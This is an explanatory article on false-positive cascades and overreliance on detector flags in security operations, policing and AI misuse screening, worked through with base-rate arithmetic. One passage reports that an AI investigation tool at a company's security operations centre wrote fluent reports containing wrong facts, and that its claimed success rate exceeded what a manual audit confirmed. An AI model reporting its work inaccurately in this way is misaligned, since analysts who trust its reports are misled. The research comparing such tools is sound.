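# False-Positive Cascades and Overreliance on AI-Flagged Suspicion in Threat Detection

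## Detectors, flags and the people who act on them

Threat detection is searching large amounts of activity for the few cases that may do harm, such as a break-in to a computer network, a gun on a school's cameras, a wanted car on a motorway, or a chatbot conversation in which someone plans an attack. Software does most of the searching because no staff could look at everything. A detector is a system that scores people, events or content for signs of a threat. When the score passes a set threshold, the detector raises a flag, a report of a possible threat. A flag sent to a person or another system for action is an alert.

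Many flags point to nothing harmful. Some of these set off a false-positive cascade, in which one false flag causes further false flags, or further action, without new independent evidence. For example, if a camera system wrongly matches a man to a wanted suspect, an officer may enter his name in a database, and a second system may then flag his car. The term has no settled technical meaning outside this definition. A major contributor to cascades is overreliance, which means giving a detector's output more weight than its reliability justifies.

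### From raw data to outcome

An intrusion at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre at the University of Illinois, shows how a flag arises and what people do with it. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed the intrusion in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* using records from the centre's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers and responds to attacks.

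The raw data were network traffic records collected by a monitoring program named Zeek. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker connected to a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to scan other machines for openings. The scan set off the first alert because the server had contacted 250 different machines within five seconds. In this kind of rule, the score is a count and the threshold is a limit on that count. The SOC maintains its own rules, so people had chosen what to count and where to set the limit long before the software applied the rule that night.

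By 07:11 there were 1,101 alerts, all but one of them about the same server. An average machine on that network produced 0.14 alerts in four hours. An analyst then recognised the incident and cut the server off. This was triage, the first sorting of flags into those to investigate and those to close, and here it led directly to action. About an hour later, outside vendors confirmed that one of the downloaded files was malicious. The investigation took much longer. Analysts extracted the attacker's addresses from the logs that day, but did not obtain a copy of the server for forensic study until 23 December. The outcome, which is what people later establish about a case independently of the detector, was a confirmed break-in through the account without a password.

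The attacker's address set off five alerts in the month before the break-in, but the signal was too weak for anyone to act on. No other alert fired before or during the break-in. The rules caught the scanning that followed, and without it the attacker might have escaped notice.

Many SOCs divide this work into tiers. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual arrangement: Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and do forensics. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so the most junior analyst's decision can be final. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes triage, which disposes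 of alerts a rule has already produced, from the work of rule maintainers, who can narrow a rule and permanently change what it will flag. Some responses involve no analyst. From 2020 the Illinois centre let a router automatically block the addresses behind certain alerts, and during the November attack the router blocked the intruder's scans of internal machines before the analysts had reacted.

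### Four kinds of detector

A fixed rule, or signature, fires whenever activity matches a written pattern. One rule in Wazuh, an open-source monitoring system, fires when a web server rejects repeated requests from a single source as faulty, which often happens when an attacker is probing a site for hidden pages. Another fires on every successful login to a mail server. In a sample of 1,247 alerts that Tsegai and colleagues assembled, the first rule produced 33 alerts, all from an attack, and the second produced 433, all harmless. Analysts can always tell why a rule fired by reading it, but a rule detects only the kinds of activity its writer anticipated.

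Anomaly detection flags unusual activity. An "impossible travel" alert, for instance, fires when one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. The security company Intezer (2026) analysed more than 25 million alerts from live company networks and reported that only about 2% of location and impossible-travel alerts indicated a real compromise. VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else, were a main cause of the others. The data are the vendor's own, but the explanation is plausible.

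A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. To build a gun detector, developers supply thousands of images that people have marked as containing a gun or not, and the finished model gives each new video frame a score. Nobody writes rules for what a gun looks like, so the score can't be traced to a written rule. Classifiers also sort alerts from other detectors. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that learn from past alerts which new ones to suppress before an analyst sees them.

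The fourth kind is a language model that reads an alert or a conversation, often looks up further records, and writes a verdict with reasons. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organising such systems. Each system received one alert at a time and had to search the surrounding logs before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst. With the same underlying model, the five missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 alerts that belonged to an attack. Many of these misses followed empty searches. Four of the five closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records, although an empty result does not show that an alert is harmless.

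The design around the model mattered a great deal. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third decides between them, with a stricter standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five systems. These results come from a single attack scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts involved website scanning, so the figures may not hold for quieter intrusions.

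### Four results and four measures

Once people know the outcome, every case falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a real threat that the detector flagged, and a false negative is one that it missed. A false positive is a harmless case that the detector flagged, and a true negative is one that it did not flag. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an AI agent that triages security incidents, reports all four as whole numbers, averaged over ten runs.

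| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 461 (true positives) | 85 (false positives) | 546 |
| Not flagged | 14 (false negatives) | 234 (true negatives) | 248 |
| Total | 475 | 319 | 794 |

Four measures come from this table:

- The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real threats: 475 of 794, or 60%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real threats that the detector flags: 461 of 475, or 97%.
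- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags: 85 of 319, or 27%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real threats: 461 of 546, or 84%.

People often confuse the last two. In this table, 27% of harmless cases were flagged, while 16% of flags were false. Both percentages count the same 85 cases, but the first divides them by all harmless cases and the second by all flags.

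Sensitivity and the false-positive rate tend to rise together. The agent in *SIR-Bench* caught 99.3% of incidents in which an attacker tried many passwords, but it also flagged 39% of the harmless cases in that group. For misconfigured systems, it caught 94.0% of incidents and flagged 17.3% of the harmless cases. Lowering a detector's threshold has a similar effect, catching more threats but also producing more false flags.

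The test's 60% base rate comes from how its builders chose their cases. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) warns that research data sets typically contain far too many true positives, and cites one in which they made up 40%. At the Illinois centre, about 0.01% of alerts between late 2020 and mid-2022 belonged to successful attacks. Precision depends on both the base rate and the detector, so 84% precision in a test of this kind does not predict precision in use.

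### Flag, lead and evidence

A flag shows where someone should look. It becomes a lead when a person judges it worth pursuing. Evidence is information that helps establish what happened, and it has to come from somewhere other than the flag.

In the Illinois case, the first alert accurately reported scanning but contained nothing about a break-in. It gave the analyst who took it seriously at 07:11 a lead, whereas the malicious file was evidence. The same kind of alert can occur without an attacker. The most persistent "attacker" in the centre's blocking records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that one of the SOC's own members had set up to test the blocking system. Practitioners call such an alert a benign trigger because it correctly reports the behaviour it was built to find, but the behaviour is harmless. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, drew on interviews with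 21 practitioners and found that benign triggers accounted for most of what people describe as false positives.

A face match, too, only gives officers a name to check. To establish whether that person was at the scene, they need evidence that does not derive from the match, such as a witness or a phone record.

Language models make the distinction harder to keep because their flags read like an investigator's findings. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined a tool of this kind at the SOC of a large internet company. The tool's own count of successful investigations was high, but a manual audit confirmed only 64.7%, mainly because the model had produced plausible reports containing wrong facts. Li and colleagues had an interest in the comparison because they were testing their own replacement for the tool. Still, the gap between claimed and confirmed success matters because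 a reader short of time may accept a fluent report without opening the logs. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking.

### Where detectors work

SOCs supply most of the published data on flags. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, reports that the typical team has about ten people and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. For 85% of respondents, the main trigger for a response is an alert from security software on individual computers. These teams have adopted AI quickly. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which covers the following year's survey of 444 practitioners, reports that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

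In a second setting, companies that run AI services scan conversations for misuse, such as threats of violence or requests for help with malware. A flag may lead to an automatic refusal or go to a reviewer, who can close the case, suspend the account or make a referral. A referral means reporting the user to the police or another authority that has not requested the report.

Police forces use cameras that read number plates and software that compares faces with a collection of photographs. Schools buy programs that scan pupils' messages for signs of violence or self-harm, and camera systems that look for guns. The first person to see a flag from one of these systems may be an employee of the vendor, a school official or an officer on patrol.

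A flag in a SOC usually concerns a machine, which analysts can take offline and examine until they know what happened. In the other two settings, a flag usually concerns a person, and if it is about what that person intends to do, there may never be an outcome to check it against.

### How many alerts there are, and how many nobody investigates

The best figures come from counting alerts in a SOC's own logs, which few organisations release. Yang and colleagues counted 115.6 million alerts at the Illinois centre over 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. Alerts averaged about 134,700 a day up to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, after the centre had introduced automatic blocking and improved its rules. In the later period, 27% of alerts came from failed attacks, 49% were benign triggers, and another 24% remained unexplained. The count covers only alerts from the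 network monitor at one research centre with an unusually open network.

Automatic blocking handled 44.9% of the later Illinois alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Analysts at the company that Li and colleagues studied needed 10 to 20 minutes for each serious alert. Even at ten minutes each, the remaining Illinois alerts would have taken about 2,300 hours of work a day, so the team could have fully investigated only a small fraction of them.

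Surveys are weaker evidence because they collect respondents' estimates. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper by Mathias Fuchs sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, gives the share of alerts that go uninvestigated as nearly half and cites the SANS 2025 SOC Survey. The published survey report contains neither that figure nor a count of alerts. SANS's figure on false positives is better documented. In *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, Lemon (2025) reports that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. About 300 people responded, judging by the counts and percentages in the report, which a network-security vendor sponsored.

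For the uninvestigated share, that leaves surveys by companies that sell remedies for the problem, and they disagree widely:

- The Ponemon Institute questioned 649 practitioners in North America. Content Engine LLC's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* gives an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with 63% uninvestigated. The sponsor was Crogl, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, as TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) notes.
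- Vectra AI questioned 1,450 security professionals. Techzine's *AI redt SOC-teams niet van ruis op de lijn* gives 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024, and again 63% left unhandled.
- Prophet Security's survey of 250 people produced a much lower uninvestigated share, 28%, according to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026).

The Prophet survey, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), found a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean close to 1,000, because a few very large organisations pull the mean upwards. An average of 3,000 or 4,000 alerts a day may therefore describe hardly any real SOC. Many receive a small fraction of that number, and the one in Illinois received several times as many.

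## Why most flags for rare threats are false

When threats are rare, even a detector that seldom errs produces mostly false flags. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and expanded it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is.

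Axelsson introduces the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test finds 99 of them. It also gives a positive result for 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, or 1%. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

### Axelsson's premises

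To apply this to intrusions, Axelsson imagined a small network with a couple of dozen users and made five assumptions about it:

1. The network produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. An audit record is a log entry for a single action, such as opening a file.
2. Attackers attempt at most two intrusions a day.
3. An average intrusion leaves traces in ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of logs.
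4. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles every alarm.
5. The officer will stop trusting the alarms if about half of them are false.

The first three assumptions determine the base rate. Two intrusions of ten records each make 20 hostile records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. The other two assumptions set the standard the detector has to meet.

The fifth assumption has the least support. Axelsson knew of no experiments on people who watch for intrusions, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. He took these to mean that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

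Under the second assumption, attempts count as real threats, which greatly affects precision. At the Illinois research centre, precision was about 27% if failed attacks were counted as real threats and about 0.01% if they were not.

### Deriving precision

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a threat once there is a flag. It follows from counting the two ways in which a flag can arise. The share of all cases that are threats and also flagged is the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. The share that are harmless and also flagged is the rest of the cases multiplied by the false-positive rate. Together these make up all the flags, so:

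precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

If 1 in 50,000 records is a real threat, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 will produce mostly false flags. True flags make up 0.00002 × 0.7 = 0.000014 of all records, and false flags make up 0.99998 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Precision, the share of flags that are true, is 0.000014 ÷ 0.001014, or about 1.4%. If the false-positive rate falls to 1 in 100,000, false flags make up only 0.00001 of all records and precision rises to 58%.

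Daily counts make the same point. Axelsson bundled the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, two of them hostile.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |

Perfect sensitivity would add 0.6 true flags a day and leave the 100 false ones. Because sensitivity can't exceed 1, a detector that starts at 0.7 can increase its true flags by at most 43%. The false-positive rate can change by a much larger factor, and cutting it to a hundredth of its current value would remove 99 of the 100 false flags.

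The ratio of true flags to false flags equals the ratio of threats to harmless cases, multiplied by sensitivity and divided by the false-positive rate. This network has about 50,000 harmless records for each hostile one. For half of the flags to be real, sensitivity must therefore be about 50,000 times the false-positive rate. Even a detector that catches every threat can wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless record in 50,000. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits what an intrusion detector can achieve, and that it must be below 1 in 100,000.

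An unflagged record, on the other hand, is almost certainly harmless, but mainly because threats are so rare. Even with the detector switched off, 99.998% of unflagged records would be harmless. For the same reason, a detector's accuracy, the share of all cases it classifies correctly, is a poor measure of its performance when threats are rare.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold is the usual way to reduce false flags, but the detector then misses more threats. Engineers plot this tradeoff as a curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. The curve runs from the point where the detector flags nothing and both rates are 0 to the point where it flags everything and both are 1. Flagging cases at random would produce a straight line between those points, so a useful detector's curve must stay above that line.

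Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, show the trade-off on live data. They built a detector for malicious packages that attackers upload to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download packages of Python code. Over 37 days, they tested it on 91,824 packages, of which 216 were malicious. This base rate of about 1 in 425 is far higher than Axelsson's. Each row below shows the same detector with a different threshold, chosen to keep the false-positive rate under a limit.

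| Limit on false-positive rate | Malicious packages flagged | Malicious packages missed | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 208 | 8 | 27,478 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 196 | 20 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 36 | 781 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 124 | 81 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 139 | 35 | 69% |

At the strictest setting, about two in three flags are correct, but nearly two-thirds of the malicious packages are missed. The loosest setting misses only eight but raises more than 27,000 false flags. The table doesn't show which setting is best, because that depends on how serious each kind of error is.

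### When a flag justifies action

Suppose that a flagged case has a probability *p* of being a real threat. Acting on a harmless case costs *F*, the cost of a false alarm, and ignoring a real threat costs *M*, the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

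*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If both errors are equally harmful, a flag justifies action only when the threat is more likely than not. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a probability above 1% is enough. Even the 1.4% precision in Axelsson's worse case would justify acting on every flag if a miss did more than about 71 times as much harm as a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm, *F*, also depends on the action. Needlessly glancing at a log does almost no harm, while needlessly disconnecting a server or detaining a person does a great deal, so the same flag can justify checking the log but not the other two actions.

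The rule applies to the probability of each case, and strong flags can raise average precision enough to obscure weak ones. Suppose that for PyPI a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, so acting on a flag makes sense when the probability that it is real exceeds roughly 1%. The 1% setting is then better than the 10% setting, even though the 10% setting's overall precision is 2.1%. Loosening the detector from the 1% setting to the 10% setting adds 16 true flags and 8,371 false ones, so only 0.19% of the added flags are real. Going from 0.1% to 1% easily passes the same test, since 11% of the flags it adds are real.

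The derivation assumes that prompt action prevents the harm and that every false alarm does the same damage. In practice, the hundredth false alarm of the day does more damage than the first because it takes time from other cases. The damage can also fall on different people. When police stop the wrong man, he suffers most of the damage from the false alarm, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

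Acting on flags has drawbacks even when none of them are false. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) models a simplified system with three states and three possible responses. In this model, even with perfect detectors, responding in the middle stages of an intrusion is sometimes worse in the long run than resetting the system occasionally.

### Cheap checking

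Low precision does little harm when flags are few and quick to check. Montaruli and colleagues also tried their detector for a multinational software company that wanted to vet the outside Python packages in its products. These packages had 1,596 releases in the same 37 days, none of them malicious. The researchers used the threshold from the 10% row above because the company cared more about catching an attack than about saving time. The detector raised 46 flags, all false, so its precision was zero. But that was only 1.24 flags a day, which an engineer could clear in a few minutes.

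On PyPI as a whole, the same setting produced about 247 false flags a day. Reviewing them at a minute each would take maintainers about four hours a day, and they have only about 20 minutes a week to spare. They had tried a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false positives.

Making flags easy to check is therefore a good answer to Axelsson when the set of things to watch is small and well defined. It fails when the volume grows, even if the detector and the effort per check stay the same. It also leaves his fifth assumption untested, since an engineer who never sees a real threat may stop looking carefully.

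### A second test

Running a second test on the cases flagged by the first can remove many of the false flags. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding security holes, gives an example with a base rate of 5%, or 50 real cases in 1,000. The first test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, so it flags 45 real cases and 285 harmless ones, a precision of 14%. The second has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. If the two tests err independently, both flag about 38 real cases and 29 harmless ones, and precision rises to 57%.

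Adding the second test raises precision but lowers sensitivity. The first test alone misses five real cases, and the pair misses about 12. The final precision also depends on how precise the first test is. If the same second test followed Axelsson's detector, which had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would rise from 1.4% to only about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the second test repeats the first one's mistakes, the gain shrinks and can disappear.

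Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, arranges its misuse detectors in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a lightweight probe that reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Much of the appeal is that this saves compute, because the more powerful classifier has to examine only a small part of the traffic.

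### Screening a higher-risk group

Axelsson's base rate is low because his detector examines everything. Searching where threats are more common raises precision without changing the detector. London police, for example, use live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist, so the base rate is the share of passers-by who are on the list.

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from the same deployments. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 98% of alerts were right. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's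 *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but the figures come from the police.

Both forces had about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, but precision was close to 100% for one and zero for the other. A single false alert is too little to estimate a rate from, and the two forces may have used different watchlists. Even so, the base rates must have differed greatly. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists results by location. At four crime hotspots in early January, the cameras scanned an estimated 61,000 faces and produced 33 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false. That is about one person on the watchlist for every 1,850 faces.

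Everyone in the chosen group, however, faces a greater risk of a false flag than people elsewhere. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, which is fair for ten cases. But according to South East Londoner, a local news site, the force's annual report also attributes demographic imbalances in alerts to the choice of crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived areas. The site also notes that the arrests do not follow the distribution of offences across London. Precision does not account for wanted people who go unflagged because they are in places without cameras.

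### Counting incidents instead of events

Axelsson's result depends on what counts as one case, a difficulty he acknowledged. An analyst does not need to handle every suspicious record separately. At the Illinois centre, one decision dealt with all 1,100 alerts about the compromised server.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, measured the effect of grouping. They tested five research detectors on logs from the computers of a large technology company's customers. The detectors look for unusual processes, files and network connections, called nodes. On a server that attackers had hijacked to mine cryptocurrency, the detector Nodlink flagged 27,329 hostile nodes and 39,817 harmless ones. Many were repeated runs of the same program. Grouping reduced these to 112 hostile items and 321 harmless ones.

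Grouping the flags would leave an analyst with 433 items to examine instead of 67,146. But precision fell from 41% to 26%, because the attack had repeated its programs more often than the harmless software had. For another detector, Magic, it fell from 12% to about 1%. The flags that remain after grouping may therefore be less trustworthy on average than one would expect from the original count.

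Grouping by user can also be misleading because it makes the base rate look far more manageable. Axelsson's network has about 24 users and two intrusions a day, so if each intrusion involves one user, the base rate is about 8% per user, compared with 2 in 100,000 per event. But each user generates more than 4,000 events a day. If a single alarm is enough to flag a user, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 events will lead to about 98% of innocent users being flagged every day. Grouping by user helps only if the system weighs a user's events together and requires more than one odd event to flag them.

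### Waiting for repeated signals

One way to weigh events together is to wait for more flags. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and each day the detector flags 70% of intruders and 5% of ordinary users. After one flag, the chance that the user is an intruder is 1.4%. It rises to 16% after flags on two consecutive days, and to 73% after three.

Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, turned this idea into what they call waiting-time policies. Acting on every signal is expensive because most signals are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so they calculated how long to wait after a signal to minimise expected cost. Because the optimal policy is hard to apply in many organisations, they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy, which does not plan as far ahead. In their simulations, it behaved much like the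 optimal policy and did better than two policies common in practice: a Bayes policy, which goes by the current probability of an intrusion, and an "m-strike" policy, which acts after a fixed number of signals.

Simulated users are easier to tell apart than real ones. A night-shift worker may trigger the same rule every night for the same harmless reason, so the tenth flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Waiting for repeated signals also gives a real intruder more time. A policy that waited for a second day's signal would have been useless against the Illinois attacker, who acted within minutes. Repeated signals suit slow threats, such as an employee who gradually copies confidential files, much better than fast ones.

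### Unusual is not the same as hostile

Axelsson treated the false-positive rate as something better engineering might reduce. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave reasons why the rate is hard to reduce for anomaly detectors in particular. They wanted to know why so few organisations used these detectors after many years of research.

Sommer and Paxson mainly argue that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble none of them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from ordinary activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if its examples cover nearly all harmless activity, and network traffic is too varied for that. A new program or an unusually large backup can look as strange as an attack. Even when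 the detector is right that something is abnormal, the analyst still has to work out what it means and what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson did not reject machine learning, but they advised researchers to aim at narrow, well-understood threats.

Xiao and colleagues tested five detectors on one company computer whose activity changed every day. Over a week without any attack, three of the five had false-positive rates above 23%. About half of the false flags from two detectors, Magic and Flash, came from harmless activity that was rare in the training data. One Windows process, for instance, ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information, and the detectors flagged them all. Other false flags came from new behaviour, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting.

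The standard research data contain much less of this variety. In one widely used collection, from an exercise staged by the American defence research agency DARPA, over 96% of processes had less than 20% unfamiliar log entries. On the real computer, only about 65% of processes were below that level, and about a fifth had only unfamiliar entries.

A fourth detector, Orthrus, kept its false-positive rate below 1% because it rarely flagged anything. In the mining attack, it flagged only nine of 31,729 hostile nodes. Xiao and colleagues had more success by sorting Nodlink's flags afterwards. They grouped similar processes and dismissed those that occurred often, which lowered Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%, still thousands of times Axelsson's limit.

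### False-positive rates in 2025 and 2026

When Axelsson reviewed the published tests in 2000, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times his limit. A few came close to the limit, but one of these was tested on simulated traffic, and Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic was too uniform to be a hard test.

Detectors in published tests on standard data sets still have false-positive rates far too high for rare attacks. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports a neural network that finds 98.8% of attacks in a public benchmark, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a false-positive rate of about 2%, compared with 5.5% for an older method on the same data. By the paper's calculation, a company network with 50,000 connections an hour would still produce about 1,000 false alerts an hour. At Axelsson's base rate, one of the 50,000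 connections would be hostile, so about one flag in 1,000 would be real.

Even that estimate assumes that the 2% would hold on a live network. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a review of experimental intrusion detectors, cautions against carrying benchmark rates over to real deployments. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, a version of Montaruli and colleagues' PyPI detector found roughly 95% of malicious packages in a test collection but only 69% among live uploads. Training on live packages raised sensitivity in the later 37-day test from 71% to 83%. The threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless packages across PyPI flagged only 2.9% of those at the software company.

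Some detectors in live use have much lower false-positive rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's two-stage system, reports that the system refused 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. An earlier version had raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer figure includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.05%, but precision still depends on how rare misuse is among Claude's users.

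Of these systems, only London's face recognition has a false-alert rate clearly below 1 in 100,000. A motion put to the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) debate reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025, or about 1 in 250,000. The task is easier in one important respect, because the police supply photographs of the people they want and the software looks for a resemblance. An intrusion detector often has to recognise an attack for which it has no description. The police figures leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, so they do not show how much sensitivity the force gave up to keep false alerts so rare.

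## How one false flag leads to others

The calculations so far treated each false flag as a separate mistake. In a false-positive cascade, the first mistake leads to all the later ones, so preventing it would prevent them too. Unrelated false alarms may be just as numerous, but they have separate causes. If a school system's cameras mistake an umbrella for a rifle at one school and a drill for a pistol at another, preventing the first error would not prevent the second.

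Many flags lead to ordinary investigations, in which people find new evidence, such as the malicious file at the Illinois research centre. A cascade occurs only when someone later in the process treats the flag itself as the evidence.

### Copying earlier choices

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a similar process among people in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something of unknown value. Each person has a private signal, a hint that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people chose but not their signals.

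Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time. The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. If the first two make the same choice, the third should make it too, even if her own signal is against it, because two earlier choices outweigh one signal. Others then can't infer her signal from her choice, so the fourth person faces the same situation, and so does everyone after him. With these numbers, the line settles on the wrong choice about one time in four. If people could see one another's signals, a long line would almost always get it right.

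A reviewer who doubts a flag but approves it because two colleagues did is in the third person's position. False-positive cascades also include cases that the economists' model doesn't cover. Everyone in the model has some evidence and a good reason to ignore it, while a program that imports another program's blocklist has no evidence of its own. In the model, a small amount of public information can reverse a cascade, because people know that the line's agreement rests on very little. But people who receive a flag from three sources often don't know that it has a single origin, so they may need far more persuading.

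### One faulty rule on many machines

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a routine update to its virus definitions, the patterns its software looks for. One pattern, meant for a virus called Wecorl, also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows XP needs to run many of its basic services. When the software removed or quarantined the file, the affected computers lost their network connections, and many restarted repeatedly.

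The Associated Press reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and that Kentucky's state police told officers to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. McAfee estimated that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its business customers. The company withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

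This is a borderline cascade, since no computer's flag caused another's. The false judgement was in the definition file, and each machine repeated it and acted on it without checking anything else. It belongs here because thousands of reports of the same virus in one morning look like an outbreak from a control room, yet they contain no more evidence than the first report did. Vendors can limit the damage by releasing an update to a small share of machines first, which doesn't correct the rule but gives people time to notice the error.

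### Detectors that copy one another

Antivirus companies can see each other's verdicts on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of antivirus products and shares the results. Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, tested whether its competitors copied these verdicts and described the test on its research blog in 2010. It made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, as many as 14 other companies' products were flagging the files Kaspersky had falsely flagged.

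Kaspersky had an interest in showing that competitors relied on its work, and it acknowledged that overly aggressive detection methods probably caused some of the flags. But it is hard to explain all the flags that way. Companies also had a reason to copy each other's flags. Magazines often tested antivirus products on files that other products had already flagged, so a company that correctly left a harmless file alone could get a lower score for missing a virus.

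In a later, larger study of VirusTotal, *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Shuofei Zhu and colleagues recorded the daily verdicts of 65 antivirus engines on more than 14,000 files for a year. They found some groups of engines so strongly correlated that they thought researchers should not treat them as independent. The correlation does not prove that engines copy each other, because some companies license the same underlying engine and others may use similar methods. But researchers commonly label a file malicious once a chosen number of engines flag it, and a single correlated group may be enough to reach that number, whatever the cause of the correlation.

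### What a copied flag is worth

The error caused by copying is easy to calculate using odds. Odds of 1 to 10,000 mean one real threat for every 10,000 harmless cases. A flag multiplies the odds by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. If a detector flags 90% of threats and 0.9% of harmless cases, each flag multiplies the odds by 100.

If the odds of a real threat start at 1 to 10,000, a flag that multiplies them by 100 raises them to 1 to 100, or about a 1% chance. A second flag from an equally good detector that errs independently multiplies them by 100 again, giving even odds. If the second detector merely copies the first, its flag would follow whether or not the threat was real, so the odds stay at 1 to 100. A person who mistakes the copy for independent confirmation will believe the chance of a threat is 50% when it is about 1%.

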